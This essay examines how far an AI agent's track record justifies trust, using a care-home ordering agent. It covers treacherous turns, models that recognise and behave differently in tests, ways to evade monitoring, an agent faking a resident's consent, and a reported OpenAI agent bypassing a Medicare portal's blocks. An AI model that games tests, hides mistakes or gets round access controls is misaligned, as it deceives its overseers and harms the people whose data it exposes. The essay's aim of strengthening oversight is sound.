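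The orders may not be independent either. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, write that the assumption of independence holds only approximately, at best, for a program that makes one decision after another. Suppose the 1,000 orders were repeat prescriptions for the same 50 residents, and the agent gets each resident's order either always right or always wrong. The record then contains only 50 independent trials, and the agent could still get orders wrong for 6% of new residents.

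Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with records that omit the type of failure. A car's safety monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. If a log lists both as "failure", an assessor can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from it, even when trying to be cautious. The care home's log should likewise distinguish a request that the agent wrongly refused from one that it wrongly answered.

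Counting near failures is one way to learn about rare failures before they happen. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends this for cars, because near misses are usually much more common than crashes, and correcting their causes can build confidence faster than crashes occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues take a similar approach to language models. They estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each test request, even if the answer it gave was harmless. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so the researchers can extend the trend to many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

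The forecasts are much more informative than "no failures so far", but an error of a factor of ten can mean 150 bad orders a day instead of 15. The forecasts also rely on the ten riskiest requests in the test set and assume later requests will come from the same mix as the test requests.

### When conditions change

The rule of three makes the same assumption. Suppose the agent never makes a mistake with a familiar pharmacy but mishandles one order in ten from a pharmacy the resident hasn't used before. In the original home, 1 order in 1,000 went to an unfamiliar pharmacy, so the agent's failure rate was 1 in 10,000 and it had a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 orders without a mistake. In the new homes, 1 order in 20 goes to an unfamiliar pharmacy, so the same agent has a failure rate of 0.5%, or 250 bad orders a day, well above the supposed limit of 150.

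Old evidence still has some value after conditions change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, try to calculate how much. In their invented example, a driverless car has driven through a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Dangerous situations make up 9% of its summer driving and 14% of its winter driving, so an assessor is 90% confident that the car will be at least as safe in summer. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter runs count for only about as much as 120 failure-free summer runs. If the car already has 200 failure-free summer runs, adding the winter ones raises the assessor's confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs from 84.4% to 89.9%. More winter runs would hardly raise it further.

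These figures depend on the assessor's starting beliefs, and the method deliberately assumes the worst that those beliefs allow. But the example is favourable, because the new conditions are probably easier. The new care homes, by contrast, have more unfamiliar pharmacies than the old one did, so their managers have less reason to count the original 1,000 orders as evidence.

When a harm is very rare, conditions may change before an agent's record is long enough to show that it is safe. *Certified Control* (2021) says driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles before anyone could be 95% confident that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who kill about one person per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had almost reached that distance by June 2026. But the calculation applies to one kind of car under stable conditions, and Waymo has changed its software and where its cars drive.

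### From small stakes to large

Expanding from one home to 500 gives the agent more of the same work, and limiting how many homes are added at a time can control much of the risk. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new type of system in stages, so that safe operation at one scale supports moving to the next. If the agent handled 30,000 orders for ten homes over 30 days without a mistake, the upper limit for all 500 homes would fall to about five bad orders a day, provided the ten were typical.

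An agent's earlier work may contain no evidence about how it will use new powers. Suppose a supplier expects to earn £1,000 from the home's future custom. It would lose money by taking payment for a £20 order and shipping nothing, but it would profit by doing the same with a £5,000 order. An honest supplier and an opportunistic one will therefore both deliver every £20 order. If the manager starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely, she should still think so after 1,000 small deliveries, even though the beta formula will give the supplier a score of 0.999.

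An agent's good conduct is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that an untrustworthy agent would have behaved differently. An agent that confuses two residents with the same surname will probably do so when ordering paracetamol as well as insulin, so a long clean record on small orders makes that kind of carelessness unlikely. The same record is much weaker evidence about conduct that becomes attractive, or even possible, only when more is at stake.

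If designers rewarded an ordering program for fast deliveries, anything that speeds up a delivery can affect it much as £5,000 can tempt a person. While the program could only draft orders, it couldn't get an antibiotic sooner by revealing a diagnosis, but with permission to disclose data, it can. Kuipers mentions a more dramatic case from the film *Terminator 2*, in which an AI called SkyNet runs the American nuclear arsenal with "a perfect operational record" until its frightened operators try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. Nobody had tried to switch it off before, so its record contained no evidence about how it would react.

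The manager can create some of the missing evidence by staging large cases. She might send the agent a £5,000 order that never reaches a supplier, or have a colleague pose as a pharmacy that offers faster delivery in return for a diagnosis. These tests are worth doing, but they work only if the agent behaves in them as it would in a real case.

### Behaving well to gain freedom

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a sufficiently capable AI could defeat any such test. In outline, his argument is:

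1. People would shut down or alter an AI if they discovered that its goals conflicted with theirs.
2. An AI with such goals, if it is intelligent enough to understand this, will cooperate for as long as people can stop it.
3. An AI with good goals will also cooperate.
4. So cooperation during this period doesn't distinguish the two.
5. Once the AI with bad goals is powerful enough that nobody can stop it, it has no further reason to cooperate.

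Bostrom calls the sudden change in conduct a treacherous turn. He imagines that for years beforehand, AI systems become safer as they become more intelligent. Driverless cars, for example, crash less as they improve, and people reasonably conclude that greater intelligence makes machines safer. Their evidence is real, but it all comes from a period when trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs would both cooperate.

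The change doesn't require deceit. In another of his examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by behaving as the sponsor would like. When it becomes more capable, it finds that it could achieve the goal more fully by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The AI never pretended to have a different goal, and it had behaved well only because it had no alternative.

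The argument is logically sound, but it depends on demanding conditions. The AI must have stable, long-term goals, understand its situation, and hide its intentions without making a mistake. An agent that could do only some of this would probably make clumsy attempts at deception first, and people could catch it. But if its developers then trained it until those attempts stopped, they might have removed the deception or only taught the agent to hide it better.

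A much less powerful agent can also behave well to gain permission, and graduated autonomy gives it an incentive to do so. If an agent can send orders without approval after 200 clean ones, an agent that would take shortcuts when unsupervised has a reason to avoid them until then. It would have to know the rule and care about the result. A simple ordering program does neither, but a language model that has read the home's policy could at least know the rule.

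### Models that recognise tests

Strategic good behaviour requires an agent to know when people are testing it, and language models have become quite good at this. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

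Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise a test when asked. They treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice during ordinary work, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. This limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which the researchers couldn't verify.

Models don't necessarily mention what they notice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute questioned two versions of Anthropic's Claude after test conversations, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model brought up the subject without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only those remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

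Some models also act differently when they think they are being tested. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely. This correlation could have other causes, but researchers have changed how often a model acted covertly by inserting thoughts about being tested into its written reasoning or removing them. At least in those experiments, the belief itself affected the model's behavior.

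None of this shows that the models intended to deceive anyone. A model may have learned from its training texts to associate test-like questions with careful answers, without any plan to mislead. A model might even behave worse in a test because it can tell that the scenario is fictional and nobody will get hurt. To show strategic intent, researchers would need evidence that a model behaves well to get something later, such as wider permissions, and that its behaviour changes when behaving well no longer helps.

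If the agent protects birth dates only when a request looks like a test, the manager can learn little from its test results about how it handles real requests, whether or not it behaves this way intentionally. Intent becomes important when she tries to fix the problem. An agent that merely reacts to signs of a test will be easier to assess once the tests look realistic, but one with a plan may search for new signs.

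### Looking inside and watching unannounced

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a model instead of relying on its words or conduct. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and for every model it could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts well above chance. Other researchers have altered the internal signals connected with test awareness, which changed the models' safety-related behavior. A developer could use this method to test how an agent would act if it believed the situation was real.

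This is a promising reply to Bostrom, since an agent that controls its conduct may not control its internal activity. But finding that a model distinguishes tests from real use doesn't show how the distinction affects its behavior. The classifier may also be detecting an incidental difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their length or tone. And these methods require access to the model's internals, which a care home that rents its agent from a company won't have.

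The manager can more easily vary her tests and stop announcing them. Suppose the agent recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves whenever it thinks a case is real. It will misbehave in one test out of five, and ten independent tests have an 89% chance of catching it. An agent that misbehaves only when it is almost certain it isn't being tested would be harder to catch, but it would also pass up many chances to do harm. Imperfect recognition is therefore a serious handicap for a strategic agent, as long as the tests differ enough that it doesn't tend to recognise either all of them or none.

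Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations, removing the last few replies, and having the new model write its own. The result still isn't perfectly natural. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages, the models' guesses about whether a conversation was a test still depended on which model had taken part in the original.

The manager can do even better by reviewing real work. If she picks 100 of last week's disclosures at random after the agent has made them, no feature of a request can reveal whether she will review it. By then, however, any harm has already happened. A random sample can also miss rare failures, and the rule of three applies to it as it does to any other record.

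Unannounced observation is a good defence against an agent that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. It doesn't help with an agent that always behaves well because it is waiting for wider permissions, since there is no misconduct to observe yet. To guard against that risk, the home needs to limit what any agent can do alone and keep sampling its work after each promotion, when a patient agent would first have a reason to change its behaviour.

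### Whose record is it?

In the cases so far, the record has described a single agent. But the maker may retrain the agent's language model in March, connect the agent to email in April and copy it into other homes in May. The manager then has to decide whether last year's record still applies to the program she is using.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes an answer based on what a system is supposed to do and how well it does it. He starts with the system's technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data. The system's trustworthiness profile is the set of contracts (in Jacovi and colleagues' sense) it has to keep, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%". Its level of trustworthiness measures how well it is keeping them. In his simplest example, the level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if between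 70% and 90%, and 0 if lower.

On Ferrario's account, two systems are the same if they have the same function, profile and level. A system stays the same over time if all three do, even if engineers retrain its model or replace its hardware. In one of Ferrario's examples, two hospitals buy copies of a program that finds small bone fractures. One hospital retrains its copy often, on varied and carefully chosen data, while the other does so rarely and badly. The copies were identical when the hospitals bought them, but they become different systems, even if a surgeon at the second hospital tells a patient that they are the same. In another example, a company adapts its chatbot for a country with stricter rules on speech. The chief executive calls it another version of the same product, but its contracts have changed, so Ferrario's account supports the engineers who say that it is a new system.

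The proposal is helpful because it directs attention away from names and version numbers. If the home adopts a new norm about approving pharmacies, the agent has a new contract, and its old record is no evidence of whether it keeps that contract. Ferrario admits that people may resist one consequence of the proposal, which is that two parcel-sorting machines with different designs count as the same sorting robot whenever their levels match. This is a problem for someone who wants to use a record, because two agents may both get 99% of orders right while one fails residents with kidney disease and the other confuses surnames. The manager couldn't learn about either agent's mistakes from the other's record.

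Using the proposal to decide whose record counts is also circular. The manager wants last year's record to judge how trustworthy the agent is today. But to establish that today's agent is the same system as last year's, she must already know that the two are equally trustworthy. Ferrario's aim was to say what makes two systems the same, so this isn't an error on his part, but the manager needs some other way to find out whether the record carries over.

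She could have the retrained agent repeat last year's 1,000 orders without sending them. If it gets them all right, it has a clean record of its own, and the limit of 0.3% applies to it, at least for orders like those. The test works only if the maker didn't train the agent on the same orders, because it could then pass by remembering the answers. Repeating old cases also can't test anything that depends on people's reactions, such as whether the agent accepts a correction.

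A manager should treat a new tool as an expansion of the agent's scope, even if the maker hasn't changed the model. An agent that has just gained access to email may repeat every old order perfectly, but those orders didn't test whether it would email a diagnosis to the wrong address.

Ferrario's account is least satisfying when something has gone wrong. If the agent leaks the resident's birth date and the maker retrains it, the system that leaked may no longer exist by his criteria. That is reasonable for predicting the next leak, but the resident still has a complaint against the maker and the home. The maker and the home should keep the old record under the product's name. Otherwise, retraining would let the maker shed a bad record, as users of a reputation system can by discarding an identity.

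### One car's conduct and all the others'

Kuipers's claim that one car's behaviour is evidence about all the others is quite convincing for cars that run the same software at the same time. If 100 identical cars each make 10 clean trips, their results count as 1,000 trials and give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. Ten clean trips by one human driver would give a limit of about 26%, and clean trips by 99 other drivers would do little to lower it.

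This works only if the cars share more than ethical knowledge. A car with a dirty sensor, or one in a city with different road signs, may behave differently even with the same software. Copies that learn from their own surroundings also diverge, as the two hospitals' fracture programs did, and each then needs its own record.

There is evidence that copies share faults. *Certified Control* reports that Tesla owners have posted demonstrations of their own cars repeating mistakes that had led to fatal crashes. This supports Kuipers's claim, since one car's conduct was good evidence about the others. But it also shows that a fault can remain in a fleet after a fatal crash has revealed it, so people's knowledge of the cars may improve faster than the cars do.

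Shared faults also make the worst plausible outcome larger. Suppose each of the 500 homes has a nurse who chooses substitutes for a certain blood thinner, and each nurse independently has a 1% chance of believing that a dangerous drug is safe. About five nurses will probably be wrong, and it is practically impossible that all 500 will be. If the homes instead use copies of one agent with the same 1% chance of error, the average number of affected homes is still five, but there is a 99% chance that no home is affected and a 1% chance that every home is. A second copy of the agent could not catch the error, because it would approve the same dangerous drug.

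Months of clean orders from all 500 homes won't reveal such a fault if no resident has needed that substitution. When one does, her pharmacist may be the first to discover it, and the maker then has to warn the other 499 homes before they meet the same case. The homes can reduce the danger by having someone other than a copy of the agent check rare, high-risk substitutions, and by staggering updates.

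## Can trust be regained after a breach?

In one of its three false reports, the ordering agent said that a resident had approved a pharmacy she had never heard of. She learned that the pharmacy had her date of birth when it sent her a birthday card. The maker can install a corrected version of the agent by Friday, which should make the next disclosure safer, but the resident may reasonably think that somebody still owes her something.

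### What people do after a wrong

Margaret Urban Walker, the philosopher who described default trust, calls the process of putting such things right moral repair. As Wilburn reports in a review of her book *Moral Repair*, its aim is to give people back their trust and hope that they share values and will answer for what they do, or to build that trust where there was none before. In the care home, this would mean that:

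1. someone acknowledges that the disclosure happened and was wrong;
2. someone answers for it, by explaining it to the resident and accepting responsibility;
3. someone makes amends;
4. the resident regains confidence that the home's norms still hold and that they protect her too.

Between people, the wrongdoer normally does the first three. Walker (2006) argues in *Making Amends* that amends depend on accepting responsibility. Compensation without an admission of wrong, such as the home giving the resident £200 and calling it a goodwill gesture, may be generous or kind, but it doesn't count as amends.

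Regaining confidence in the norms usually requires other people. According to Laitinen, in another review of *Moral Repair*, Walker thinks that someone who expresses resentment is asking others to confirm that she has judged the violation correctly and that the norm includes her. The nurses can confirm this even though they didn't send the date. If they tell her that it's only a birthday, they cause what Walker calls a "second injury".

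Regaining trust depends less on forgiveness than one might expect. Walker holds that people can forgive without restoring the relationship, so the resident could forgive everyone involved and still refuse to let the agent handle her data. The manager could also have good evidence that the agent now works properly while the resident is still angry.

Wilburn thinks Walker says too little about the wrongdoer's character, since an admission is little comfort if the person will probably do the same thing again. A person may be sorry long before she has changed. Machines often present the opposite problem, because engineers can sometimes change an agent that can't be sorry.

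### Which parts a machine can perform

| Part of repair | What the agent can do | What the home or maker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Report the disclosure promptly and identify the norm it broke | Admit that they gave it the power to disclose and failed to check it |
| Answering for the act | Give the cause and produce the logs | Answer the resident's questions and accept the consequences |
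| Amends | Ask the pharmacy to delete the date | Pay compensation and take responsibility for the wrong |
| Confidence in norms | Wait for residents' approval from now on | Enforce the norm and show the resident that it covers her |

The agent can therefore do much useful work, and it may do some of it better than a nurse, who might forget what happened or fear for her job. But it can only imitate accepting responsibility. According to Laitinen, Walker expects repair to require some shame, vulnerability and compensating action from the wrongdoer. An agent without feelings or property isn't capable of any of these.

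*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible components of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise that it won't happen again, and a request for forgiveness. A language model can write all six in a second. Its explanation may be true and its offer of repair may be useful, but its regret is an imitation if sceptics about machine motives are right. Whether its promise is credible depends on its designers, who could block every disclosure that lacks a resident's recorded consent.

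Companies and governments don't feel regret either, yet people take their apologies seriously. The philosopher Charles Griswold defends public apologies by states and political parties. According to *Apology Forgiveness and Moral Repair* (2008), he sets a lower standard for these than for forgiveness, emphasising behaviour more than a change of heart, and values them partly because they recognise the norms that someone has violated. This suggests that an agent's apology isn't empty just because the agent lacks feeling. But a company can pay damages, and a court or parliament can question its officers. An agent's apology doesn't commit anyone to anything unless someone who can be held accountable in such ways is responsible for the agent.

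It is also unclear whether machines should apologise in human terms at all. At a seminar that Fisher, List and colleagues (2019) report in *Ethics and Trust*, the roboticist James Young asked whether society should accept machines that use human language to influence people but have no emotional or moral regulation. In the care home, "I sent your date of birth to a pharmacy you had not approved" would give the resident everything she needs from the agent, and adding that the agent feels terrible would only make it harder for her to stay angry.

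### How well apologies work

Experiments suggest that robots can't easily regain trust through what they say. University of Michigan School of Information's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but overall, repair strategies restored only slightly more trust than no repair.

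How well a robot can repair trust depends partly on what people believe about it. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* reports an experiment in which 400 people worked online with a robot that picked boxes in a warehouse. The robot made three mistakes over ten boxes, and after each one it apologised, denied the mistake or promised to do better. Apologies and denials worked better on participants who attributed more conscious experience to the robot. A designer might therefore be able to restore trust by making a robot seem more conscious, without improving the robot.

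Where the robot puts the blame also matters. Several studies favour apologies in which the robot blames itself. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites one by Kim and colleagues, in which self-blame restored more trust after failures of competence than blaming outside factors did. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed outside factors. These results need not conflict, since one concerns apologies and the other explanations. Neither is a good basis for a script, because the agent should report what actually happened, whether the supplier's software mislabelled the pharmacy or the agent invented the approval.

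Denial and promises are riskier. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), denial can do worse than no attempt at repair in some conditions. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), it caused more discomfort than apology or compensation. In the online study *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot's words repeatedly failed to match its other signals. People trusted it significantly less when it promised to do better and then broke the promise than when it gave a general apology.

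No repair strategy works well for long if the failures continue. *When Robots Say No* reports that Esterwood and Robert tested repair strategies after several violations and found that none returned trust to its earlier level. Trust may have had too little time to recover because the robot kept failing, but it would have been surprising if a third apology had worked.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured the same people's trust in a robot before and after a scripted failure, and again after the robot apologised. Their opinion of how the robot communicated recovered strongly, but their confidence in its competence recovered only in part. This seems close to the right response, because an apology is evidence of better conduct only if an agent that will repeat its mistake is less likely to apologise. A language model trained to be polite will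 apologise whether or not it will repeat the mistake.

The same researchers suggest that after repeated errors, a robot should automatically ask for human confirmation or switch to a safer fallback. That would help the nurses more than a better apology, because it protects them even if the agent hasn't improved.

### Mistakes and choices

The resident might react differently if the agent had confused her with someone of the same surname than if it had invented her approval to get the tablets sooner. Malle's distinction between trust in an agent's capacity and moral trust predicts this difference. *Would You Trust Me Now?* supports the prediction, finding that failures of competence mainly affected trust in performance, while failures of integrity reduced moral trust more.

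Failures of integrity also seem harder to repair. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports an experiment in which a human or robot partner led participants into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error repaired every dimension of trustworthiness, but explaining the choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability, not its perceived benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners, so people apparently regarded the robot as having made a real choice.

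That is sensible whatever one thinks about motives, because a sensor that missed a threat may need only a repair, but a partner that accepts danger for the sake of speed will probably do so again. A failure of competence can also make people doubt a partner's integrity, a spillover effect described in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*. The home could reduce this effect by quickly finding out which kind of failure occurred and telling everyone affected.

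Trust should recover slowly even if nobody holds a grudge, and agents built on language models also tend to regain it more slowly than they gave it. The ordering agent's score for truthful reports is 18/22, or 0.82, by the beta formula. Suppose she wants a score of 0.95 before she relies on its word again. It then needs 58 more true reports in a row:

(18 + 58) / (22 + 58) = 0.95

An agent with no record would need only 18. If the maker finds the cause and fixes it, the manager may be justified in discounting the old failures. But she should first check that the fix works, for instance by giving the agent urgent orders for residents who haven't been asked.

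### How people blame robots

People blame robots, though not always for the same things they blame humans for. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues asked 316 people in two online experiments about a human or a robot that could save four people by sacrificing one. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more if it didn't make it. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

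Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In a 2016 follow-up, Malle and colleagues found the same pattern for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. The same year, Takanori Komatsu reported that Japanese students applied the same moral norms to humans and robots. In 2021, however, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found that Americans and Japanese blamed robots in similar ways, assigning more blame to a robot that failed to intervene. The effect seems real but sensitive to how the robot looks and who is judging it. Malle worked on most of the studies that found it, so independent replications would be valuable.

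The pattern may not extend beyond life-and-death dilemmas, but if it does, people might blame an ordering agent more than a nurse for waiting while a resident goes without her tablets. The manager would then face pressure to let the agent act without consent. She should resist that pressure if there is a good reason to wait.

### Who has something to lose?

Blame can make a person apologise and behave better, and if it fails, people can turn to punishment. A nurse who lies about a resident's consent may lose her job and her licence, but an artificial agent that does the same may have nothing to lose if the care home switches it off. Its developers could train it to avoid being switched off, but that might give it a reason to hide its mistakes.

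Kuipers replies that the robot's designer, manufacturer or owner does have something to lose, and that this is enough for now. In a 2024 interview study, users likewise based their trust mainly on developers' accountability, though the interviews don't show that developers are accountable in practice.

His reply is right about where sanctions have to fall, but it assumes that someone will discover the wrong, that the owner will lose more by tolerating it than by fixing it, and that the victim knows whom to hold responsible. In *Moral Vulnerability and the Task of Reparations* (2014), Walker argues that reparations fundamentally concern whether victims have the standing to call those responsible to account. She was writing about mass violence and historical injustice, but her point also applies to a resident who complains to the home and is told that the software did it. Before it gives the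 agent access to anyone's data, the home should name a person who has to answer complaints like hers.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked some of the agent's requests for information, and the agent got around the blocks. It opened non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

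Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from documents that the government later tabled in parliament.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
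| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

Nobody at Services Australia had decided to trust this agent. At most, they gave it the default trust that anyone running a public website gives visitors, which includes expecting them to accept a refusal. The government lost far more confidence in OpenAI than in the agent. Ministers called the effects of the breach minor, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal*) and called the way it did so unacceptable.

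Australians had some reason to be disappointed in their government too. Its own systems had not detected the intrusion, and the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. Before the announcement, Services Australia's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent.

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information. The company had publicly apologised the week before.

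These are what Walker calls acknowledgement and answering for the act, and only people could have done them. But Kwon was explaining a choice, and if governments respond like the volunteers in the hazard experiment, such an explanation will do little to restore their belief in the company's integrity.

Costly action is better evidence than an apology. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents, and has notified more than 100 organisations. Those are its own figures, and outsiders can't tell from them how much the search has missed. How promptly OpenAI reports the next incident will be more informative.

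The Australian government has mostly worked on the norms. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It plans a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify it quickly, and it will consider making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent one's AI model from causing harm. It expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

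HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had not opened an investigation into the June breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The company had suffered some embarrassment and expense. Kuipers's reply therefore depends on laws that Australia had not yet written.

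Those laws will have to avoid punishing honesty. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. Let *A* be the penalty for a breach that a company reports, *B* the penalty for one that it conceals, and *q* the chance that someone discovers a concealed breach. A company that cares only about penalties will report when:

A < q × B

If the chance of discovery is 10% and a reported breach costs $1 million, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $10 million for reporting to be cheaper. HeadTopics reports that companies will probably get some protection from penalties if they report on time, which would lower the cost of a reported breach.

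The care-home manager faces a smaller version of this problem. If she cuts the agent's permissions after every mistake it reports, and its maker trains later versions to keep their permissions, she may end up with an agent that makes just as many mistakes but reports fewer of them. She should still restrict the agent when it admits to a dangerous error, but restrict it more severely and for longer when she discovers one it concealed.
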